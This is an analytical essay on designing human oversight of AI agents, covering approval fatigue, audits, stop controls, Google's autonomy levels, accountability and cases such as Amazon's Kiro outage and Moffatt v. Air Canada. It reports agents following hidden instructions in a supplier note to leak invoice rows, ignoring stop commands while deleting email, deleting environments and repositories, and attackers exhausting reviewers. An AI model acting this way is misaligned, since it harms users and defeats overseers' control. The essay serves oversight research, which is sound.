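Requiring human approval for every action is demanding for the approver, though it looks like the safest design. Mitchell and colleagues note that the approver has to judge each decision as an expert would while tracking the agent's plan, its current state and all its past actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or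 more prompts.

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier that tries to block destructive or irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

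Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

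People did much better in a smaller experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance. The published figures imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions.

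Fatigue can't fully explain the gap between the two experiments, because Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands even early in a session. A more likely reason is that Yan's participants were mainly there to supervise and often saw objectionable actions, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish some code and saw only one.

The standing rules in Yan's study worked less well than approving each action. People chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. With these rules, people blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. A rule made in advance protects people only if they are willing to choose "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but left most of the difficult decisions for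 later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, a person had approved 133 at the time.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. An engineer who refuses the checkout rollback may want the agent to leave the deployment alone, but if the agent takes the refusal to cover only one command, it may try to install the old version some other way.

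### When acceptable steps lead to an unacceptable outcome

A careful reviewer can approve every step and still allow a result the user didn't want. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the agent is allowed to send files. The reviewer can see the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

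Hossain and colleagues tested four approval displays on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per display. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The simplest display showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. The last contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

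| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Instructions and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The combined statement did better than the log by 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference may be due to chance. When the violation depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Even with the best display, they approved almost a quarter of all unsafe requests.

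The display also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would see no warning about the violations it missed, and might trust the display more because it usually gives one.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the same problem as a mismatch between levels. People ask for a task, systems check individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. An approval record could contain 47 acceptances without showing what they led to. Huang's real cases support this argument less well than the invoice example, because they mostly involve agents that acted without asking or ignored an instruction, rather than people who approved each step.

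Approving a plan helps if the plan states the intended outcome and its limits, such as "the auditor receives totals and no invoice rows". A person or a program then has to compare the result with that statement before the file leaves the company. Approving the plan would not have stopped the agent in the example, because the agent departed from it later.

### People who take over exceptions

Escalation often means asking a person to judge a case, but Meta tried having the person do the whole job. Muse, its personal agent, can telephone US businesses to book appointments, check stock or ask for quotes. Some businesses would not talk to it. One employee reported that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI voice.

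The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports that in September 2026 Meta let Muse hand requests to trained contractors, who made the calls themselves. Meta enabled this for half of its employees. A Meta vice-president wrote that some tests suggested human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%. She said only that the agent's own rate was lower, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

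The handover created new problems. Employees worried that private information would reach the contractors by mistake, and one employee learned from a transcript that a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating the employee's bill. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have disclosed the arrangement properly before testing it, and the company withdrew it for the time being. A spokesperson described employees' response as overwhelmingly positive. In November, Meta opened Muse's calling feature to paying subscribers (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*).

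Google's earlier calling system, Duplex, better shows how much human work such an arrangement can need. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* cites figures from 2019, when people started about a quarter of the calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest, so they were involved in about 36% of all calls.

Handing a failed request to a person works when the system can recognise the failure. An agent that books appointments by phone can do this if the business hangs up. But if it books a haircut for Tuesday when the user wanted Thursday, the call looks successful and nobody takes over.

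### What an audit can establish

An audit can find mistakes that the agent made with high confidence and so didn't escalate, because the sample doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The number of outputs checked limits what the team can conclude.

Suppose a team checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

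1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If a team checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When no errors are found, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. If the team finds one error in the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

An upper bound of 1% on the error rate is useful for common, minor errors but of little use for rare, severe ones. If the agent produces 50,000 outputs a month, an error rate just under 1% would mean almost 500 wrong outputs. If one output in 10,000 causes serious harm, the team should expect five such outputs a month, but a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one.

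The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors find half the errors in the outputs they check, a clean sample shows only that the true error rate is below about 2%. Auditors should therefore have more time than everyday reviewers and better evidence, including records of what happened after the output.

The team can learn more about severe errors by sampling risky outputs more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 outputs are large refunds. A simple random sample of 300 outputs would include about six of them. If the team draws all 300 from the large refunds and finds no errors, it can put the error rate for large refunds below 1%. That could still mean several wrong refunds a month, so the team may prefer to check all of the most expensive ones before paying them.

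### Watching the agent and stopping it

Live monitoring offers a chance to act before the harm is complete. Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 suggest that people move towards this design as they get used to an agent. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops or someone interrupts it.)

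Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. This is reasonable, but Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushed new users towards manual approval.

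The interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test before release. An accountant watching an agent post entries might have no similar way to test whether one is wrong.

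People can also intervene when the agent asks a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Such questions help only when the agent is unsure. The checkout agent was confident about the deployment, so it would not have asked.

A stop control also has to work when the agent does not follow instructions. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite several stop commands from her phone, until she ended the process by hand. A stop command is only another instruction, so a stop control has to cut off the agent's access from outside.

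People must also feel free to use the stop button. Dan Leiva, a consultant interviewed in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that nobody will press it if they expect to be penalized. An engineer who stops a correct repair during an outage may have to explain the extra minutes of downtime, while one who lets a bad repair continue can blame the agent.

### Google's levels of autonomy

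Google combines several of these designs and changes which ones it uses as an agent proves reliable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five autonomy levels by the steps an agent may take alone. Here the levels are applied to the checkout incident.

| Level | What happens at the shop |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | The engineer investigates, chooses the rollback and carries it out |
| L1, assisted | The agent investigates and blames the deployment, and the engineer decides what to do and does it |
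| L2, partial | The agent prepares the rollback and carries it out once the engineer approves |
| L3, high | The agent rolls back without asking and notifies the engineer |
| L4, full | The agent rolls back, sees that payments still fail, and tries other remedies until the service is stable |

The white paper labels the steps differently in its table and its text. The table divides the work into monitor, investigate, mitigate, actuate (carry out the change) and self-direct. The text uses "approval" instead of "mitigate" and "multi-step resolution" instead of "self-direct". At L2, the table assigns mitigation to a human but actuation to automation, which makes sense only if "mitigate" means approving the mitigation. The table and text also differ on L0, where the table lists monitoring as automated but the text describes every activity as human-driven.

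Google's AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. If a mitigation fails, it investigates again and forms a new strategy, which resembles part of L4. Another company that adopts these levels should therefore list exactly which actions its agent may take, because people can interpret "L3" differently.

### How Google's safeguards would treat the checkout rollback

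Under what Google calls progressive authorization, an agent starts at L2 and moves up only for specific, well-defined situations, after sustained success on cases that experts have verified. At the shop, rolling back when payments fail soon after a deployment would be an obvious candidate for L3. The expired credential produces that same pattern, so the agent would have permission to roll back a deployment that hadn't caused the failure.

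Before the rollback, a separate control system would do a dry run, which predicts, without changing anything, what the action would do and how much of the system it would affect. It would also check that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with another action in progress. The checkout rollback would probably pass all of these checks. A dry run can show that the old version would install cleanly, but not that the credential is the real problem.

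If the control system finds that the risk is higher than usual or that the live service is in an abnormal state, it automatically downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Google's example is moving traffic away from part of its infrastructure, which is usually safe but can be dangerous when the region is at its busiest. On the day of a big sale, the shop's engineer might therefore have to approve the rollback. This gives the engineer a chance to notice the mistake, but the risk of the action triggers the request, not doubt about the diagnosis.

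The first safeguard designed to expose the wrong diagnosis is the check after the action, when the agent waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. Payments would still be failing, so the agent would start a new investigation. The shop would have lost the time taken by the rollback and the wait, but the failed attempt would be evidence that the deployment was not the cause.

If the agent still could not find the cause, it would pass the incident to an engineer with its whole investigation history, so the engineer would know not to try the rollback again. Google also gives its engineers a "Red Button" that can pause all agents' actions at once, block new ones or withdraw L3 permissions everywhere, which would help if many agents made the same mistake during a large outage.

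These safeguards are better at preventing harmful actions than useless ones, which is a sensible priority for a company whose agents can change services used by billions of people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but not how often its autonomous repairs fail or how often the system downgrades a request. The white paper therefore doesn't show how well this careful design works.

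### A rule for choosing a design

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The gate always blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The sorting should also depend on whether anyone can detect the mistake, because a person's approval does little good if they can't see what is wrong.

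A team can apply the following rule to each kind of action:

1. If a mistake could do severe harm before anyone could notice and reverse it, a person should approve the action first. If the available evidence would not let that person see the mistake, the agent should not take the action, and a person should do the work.
2. If the harm is limited and mistakes show up quickly, the agent can act alone, with an automatic check afterwards, a stop control and a person to take over failures.
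3. If the harm is limited but mistakes stay hidden, the agent can act alone, but the team should audit a sample.
4. If harmless steps could add up to a harmful result, a person should also approve the intended outcome, and the team should check the result against it.

| Output | Severity of a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Is it easy to detect? | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis for an engineer | Usually lost time | Yes, apart from the time | Often only after the incident | No gate, with an audit against the confirmed cause |
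| Rollback | Moderate | Usually | Yes, if the alert doesn't clear | Autonomous for minor services, approval for critical ones |
| Refund | Depends on the amount | Often not | Easy before payment, harder afterwards | Automatic up to a limit with an audit, approval above it |
| Patient message | Possibly severe | No | Hard, especially if something is missing | Approval of every message |

A rollback's place in this table can depend on what else it would remove. Google warns that when AI agents make many changes in quick succession, restoring an old version may also remove security patches and bug fixes added since. A team should check for such losses before letting an agent roll back on its own.

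Payment software can prevent some refund mistakes without human review. If it can only return money to the account that paid, the agent can't send a refund to the wrong account. A person can then consider whether the customer should get a refund, which is harder for software to decide.

Physicians need to approve drafted replies to patient messages, but their approval is a weak check, since physicians in the simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A clinic could ask the physician to read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before seeing the draft. This might reduce anchoring on the draft and help the physician notice missing warnings, but it would use up some of the time the draft was meant to save. If a clinic can't give its physicians that time, it should not use the agent for messages that describe new symptoms.

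### When outputs arrive faster than people can check them

The security team with 240 reports a week and time to check 120 had exceeded a limit that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time reviewers have. If outputs persistently exceed this limit, the review becomes a formality.

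Waiting times can increase even before a team reaches the limit. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that receives tasks at random times and shows that an agent can reduce the average time people spend on a task but increase the average wait. The wait grows because most AI-assisted tasks need only a quick check, while a few need long repairs that delay the tasks behind them.

A simple example shows the effect. One person receives five tasks an hour on average and needs exactly ten minutes for each. With an agent, 90% of tasks need four minutes and 10% need 50 minutes, so the average falls to 8.6 minutes. For a single queue with random arrivals, the average wait is

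λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

where λ is the number of tasks arriving per minute, E[S²] is the average of the squared task times, and ρ is the share of the person's time that the tasks take up. Without the agent, the average wait is 25 minutes. With it, the wait is about 39 minutes, although the person has less work to do. For an on-call team, a separate queue for long repairs may therefore be more useful than a slightly faster agent.

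Sending more cases to a person can also make an operation less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of reviewers who tire. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent attempts 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If a filter sends a fresh reviewer the 50 riskiest actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of those eight, the reviewer stops about six. If the reviewer has to check all 500 and, being tired, catches only 30% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops three. The paper's own results come from simulated reviewers, but Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions.

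The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates that attackers could tire human reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Slowing an agent down is unpopular because speed is often the reason for using it, but extra outputs that need a person's approval are of no use until someone has time to check them.

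### Reviewing designs or reviewing outputs

Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose a more radical answer to the shortage of reviewers, which is for engineers to review designs, intentions and policies before an agent writes the code. Google is aiming for up to four times as many code changes, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that reviewing them all line by line would exhaust people and lead them to approve changes without reading them. In operations, engineers would likewise spend less time responding to incidents and more time setting limits on how agents respond.

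There is some support for having people review policies and plans rather than individual actions. One policy can govern thousands of actions, so an hour spent on it may prevent more harm than an hour of approving commands. People also seem to review plans more attentively, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them but only 3% of permission prompts. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people are good at finding errors in plans. Google publishes no comparison of the two kinds of review.

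The main objection is that many partly correct outputs follow a sound design. The payroll model that paid everyone twice could have come from a good specification, and so could a repair plan that renews the wrong credential. METR's maintainers also would have rejected many changes that passed automated tests.

Having engineers give up incident work is also risky. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially, yet AI Operator passes incidents to an engineer when it can't find the cause. People who are out of practice are least prepared when they have to take over, as Bainbridge warned about industrial automation.

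A team can check every output without a person reading it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of making coding agents check their work, using seven models and two benchmarks. In the most cost-effective designs, a separate model inspected the result and sent its findings to the agent so that the agent could fix its work. Four versions of this review raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on the other, and increased the total cost by at most 25%. Rejecting the agent's finished work and telling it to continue produced smaller gains on the first benchmark, at 60% to 76% extra cost.

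Checks can also do damage. In one case, an agent told to test its own work deleted a repository to prepare for another test and failed a task that it had completed in a run without those instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave the separate reviewer no permission to change the work, a sensible precaution for any automated check on a live service.

Google's proposal similarly requires the agent that writes code to be isolated from the agent that writes its tests or reviews it, so that they don't share a misunderstanding. Outputs are therefore still checked, but software does most of the checking.

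Having people approve a policy and automated checks review each output is reasonable for code and minor incidents, where software can test the result and a team can usually reverse a mistake quickly. It is much less convincing for patient messages. Even if a clinic approves an excellent policy for drafting replies and a second model checks every draft against it, a reply that leaves out "go to hospital now" can still harm the patient. Until automated checks have been shown to catch such omissions, a physician should read each message before it goes out.

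## Who is responsible for the final decision

A physician who approves a draft reply that leaves out "go to hospital now" is the last person who could have stopped it, as is an engineer who approves the mistaken checkout rollback. That makes them easy to blame, but whether they deserve it depends on what "responsible" means and on what they could have known and done.

### Four senses of responsibility

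A person can be responsible for an outcome because they caused it, had a duty to prevent it, have to explain it afterwards, or are liable for it, meaning that they have to pay for it or accept a penalty. People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. For example, an insurer pays for a fire it did not cause, and a minister may have to explain a mistake made by an official they have never met.

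Suppose the checkout agent prepares the rollback and an engineer approves it at 14:20. Rolling back and waiting to see whether the alert clears takes 12 minutes. Payments are still failing, so the engineer investigates further, finds the expired credential and renews it at 14:50.

| Sense | Who or what is responsible at the shop |
|---|---|
| Cause | The expired credential caused the outage. The agent's diagnosis and the engineer's approval together prolonged it by 12 minutes |
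| Duty | The team that owns the credential had to renew it in time. The engineer had to take reasonable care before approving |
| Explanation | The engineer has to explain the approval, and whoever set up the agent has to explain why it proposed a rollback without checking the credential |
| Liability | The shop bears the lost sales, and would normally answer to outsiders for its employees' mistakes |

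The approval accounts for 12 minutes of the 40-minute outage. Listing "engineer approved the wrong fix" as the cause in a postmortem would blame the engineer for the other 28 minutes too.

The agent is responsible only as a cause of the outcome, and its owner has to explain what it did. The agent can generate an explanation if asked, but the explanation may be inaccurate, and a penalty would mean nothing to it. So only people or companies can be responsible in the other three senses.

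### What the engineer could have known and done

How much blame the engineer deserves depends on time, authority and information. Suppose the engineer had ten minutes to spare, refusing was routine, and the report stated that the agent had not looked at the credential. Approving without looking at the credential would then be careless.

The engineer deserves much less blame if they had 30 seconds to decide and six other requests waiting. They were still formally required to check the agent's fix, but the manager who set that workload made checking impossible. If the report wrongly stated that every credential was valid, a careful engineer could have approved the fix too. And if the shop's policy is to accept the fix unless the engineer can prove it wrong, the engineer gives the approval but has little authority over the decision.

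Not knowing about a problem doesn't always excuse an engineer. One who missed the evidence because they had hidden the evidence panel to reduce clutter is responsible for hiding it, just as a driver who was going too fast to brake in time is responsible for speeding. By the same reasoning, responsibility can extend beyond the engineer to a manager who cut the on-call staff.

A decision can also be right and still turn out badly. Suppose the only possible causes are the deployment and the credential, and the engineer can investigate only one at a time. Checking the credential first wastes 3 minutes if the deployment is to blame, while rolling back first wastes 12 minutes if the credential is to blame. Checking first is better only if the chance that the credential is at fault is above 3 ÷ (3 + 12), or 20%. An engineer who reasonably put that chance at 10% was right to approve the rollback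 at once, and judging the approval by what everyone knew at 14:50 would be unfair.

### The approver, the organisation and the developer

The best argument for holding the approver responsible is that people would have less reason to read what they approve if a careless approval had no consequences for them. The engineer also knows the service, sees the request before anything happens and can refuse it.

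The threat of blame helps only if the approver can find the mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers let a clearly dangerous command through, and a wrong diagnosis is far harder to see. Punishing approvers for mistakes they can't see mostly teaches them to refuse more often.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a related injustice the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and the light misled the operators into making the accident worse. The green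 check marks in the Magentic-UI study had the same flaw, because they recorded what the agent claimed to have done.

Elish argues that blame should match control. This doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine, and the engineer who had ten minutes and an honest report would be wrong to use it as a defense.

The argument for holding the organisation responsible is that the shop, not the engineer, selected the agent, gave it permission to prepare rollbacks and set the engineer's workload, and the shop keeps the savings. It can also prevent the next mistake by changing the process, whereas a reprimand leaves the next engineer with the same report and the same 30 seconds. This seems to me the strongest position for routine work, but an organisation can accept responsibility without anyone in it having to answer for a specific decision. The shop avoids this only if it can name who granted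 the permission and who set the workload.

The agent's developer is partly responsible too, because it knows how it tested the agent and can design the agent to show its evidence or report uncertainty. How responsible it is depends largely on what it told the shop. If the developer warned that the agent does not check credentials and the shop let it prepare rollbacks anyway, the shop bears most of the fault, but the developer bears much more of it if it advertised "verified root causes".

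More than one party can be fully to blame, because blame doesn't have to be divided the way money does. The engineer can be wholly at fault for not reading the report while the shop is wholly at fault for a policy that discouraged reading it. People often overlook this when they argue about these positions, and assume that blaming the developer more means blaming the engineer less.

### Can there be harm that nobody is responsible for?

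In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". In his view, it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so in some cases neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. Blaming either of them would then be unjust, and there is no one else to hold responsible.

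The argument is strongest when nobody had reason to expect that kind of failure. It is much weaker for the usual partly correct output, because people can predict how often an agent errs even if they can't predict which outputs will be wrong. Meta knows that Diviner gives no useful direction in about 40% of scored cases. An operator that gives such an agent control of a live service can't claim to be surprised when one of its diagnoses is wrong.

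The responsibility gap Matthias describes is also mainly about blame. Even if nobody deserved blame for the rollback, someone would still have to explain it, and a law or contract could still require someone to pay. Courts have long held people liable without fault for some harms, such as those done by dangerous animals.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to avoid such gaps. They argue that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

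The checkout agent fails the tracking condition because it responded to the time of the deployment and would have proposed the same rollback whatever the state of the credential. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on the staff. An engineer who approves the rollback without knowing which checks the agent skips doesn't satisfy that condition, but the colleague who wrote the agent's instructions might. On this account, an approval button isn't enough for meaningful control, and it isn't always necessary. An agent that restarts minor services without approval can be under meaningful control if it responds to the right evidence and someone who understands its limits is responsible for it.

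The account is hard to apply because both conditions can be met to different degrees. A company could nominally meet the tracing condition by sending one employee on a course. People's reasons also conflict. The shop may want fewer refunds while its customers want what they were promised, and the account alone doesn't settle which of these reasons the agent should track.

Ben Green is more sceptical of human oversight. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also found that requiring oversight makes it easier to justify algorithms that should not be used at all. An agency can answer complaints by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official then takes the blame.

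The physicians in the simulation caught a third of the faulty drafts, so a weak check may be better than none. Green's objection still holds, because the relevant comparison may be between using the drafts with weak review and not using them at all. A clinic that adopts the agent only because "a physician approves everything" may be worse off than it would be with neither the agent nor the rule.

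Human review sometimes works very well, as it did for notes produced by speech recognition. This supports Green's proposal to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify doing so and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should be able to review and reject the plan. A private company can't put its plan to voters, but it can test its reviewers with planted errors before it relies on their approval.

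### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to examine their costs, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It confirmed an interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, but blamed user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had enquired about the interruption. A spokesperson told Reuters reporters Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh that the region was in mainland China and that the disruption was brief. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user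 error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

The two sides also disagree about a second, earlier outage. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved another Amazon AI tool. Amazon says it is entirely false that a second event affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

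The accounts of the December outage conflict less than the exchange suggests, because the newspaper's sources describe what the agent did, while Amazon describes the lapse that made it possible. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees added that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers, who normally need a second person's approval, did not need it in this case. If all of this is right, narrower permissions or a second approver might have prevented the outage, and so would a less destructive choice by the agent.

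Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have made the same mistake and deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have.

Attributing the incident to "user error" also doesn't fully settle who was responsible. Neither account identifies who gave the engineer such broad permissions or whose duty it was to notice. Amazon responded with staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which makes sense only if the process was partly at fault. Similar lapses seem to be common elsewhere. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, in which 96% did not trust AI code to work correctly but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

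A later outage at Amazon's retail business is closer to the checkout example. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's second rebuttal to 11 March. In it, Amazon stated that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

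Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. The first claim is hard to accept if "cause" covers everything that contributed. The engineer followed the advice, the tool produced it, someone had left the wiki out of date, and the systems did not contain the damage. Amazon knows better than outsiders which of these mattered most. But "user error" refers only to the engineer, who may have had no way of knowing that the page was old, and this is the pattern Elish warns about.

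Reports differ on whether Amazon then changed its sign-off rules.

| Measure | Who reports it | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for access to live AWS systems, after December | Amazon | Confirmed |
| Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | The Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* | Denied, according to Fortune (2026) |
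| "Controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | CNBC, from internal documents, according to Roytburg | Denies any new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools |
| Two reviews and written documentation for changes, during a 90-day reset of 335 critical systems | Business Insider, from internal documents, according to NDTV | No reply to this report in Amazon's posts |

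All of these reports could be accurate except the one about senior engineers. A rule requiring two reviews for every change to a critical system would also cover AI-assisted changes. It would arguably be better than a rule specific to AI, since a reviewer can't always tell how a colleague produced a change.

According to the Financial Times, an early version of a document for Amazon's review meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. There may have been a good reason, such as an error in the claim. But engineers can't explain an outage properly if a possible factor is removed from the document without a note of who removed it and why.

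### When a company's chatbot misinforms a customer

The best-known ruling on a wrong answer from a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within days, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

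Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

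Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. A business therefore can't safely rely on customers to catch its chatbot's errors. In the headphones example, a customer who bought the headphones because of the promised 60-day return period and tried to return them on day 45 would have a similar argument.

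The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent because it is a small-claims decision by one tribunal member and doesn't bind courts. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) sees it as an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools that companies had programmed in advance.

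Air Canada's defense was also poor because it relied on its contract terms without producing them and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that produced clear terms or evidence of careful testing might do better, because the claim requires negligence, not just a wrong answer.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

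The European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises the article as requiring providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Under the detailed wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, who use the systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

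Together, the articles address most of what the engineer lacked in the harder versions of the checkout case, since "support" could reasonably include enough time. However, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. Awareness may also not be enough, since a tired reviewer who is fully aware of the bias can still miss the error.

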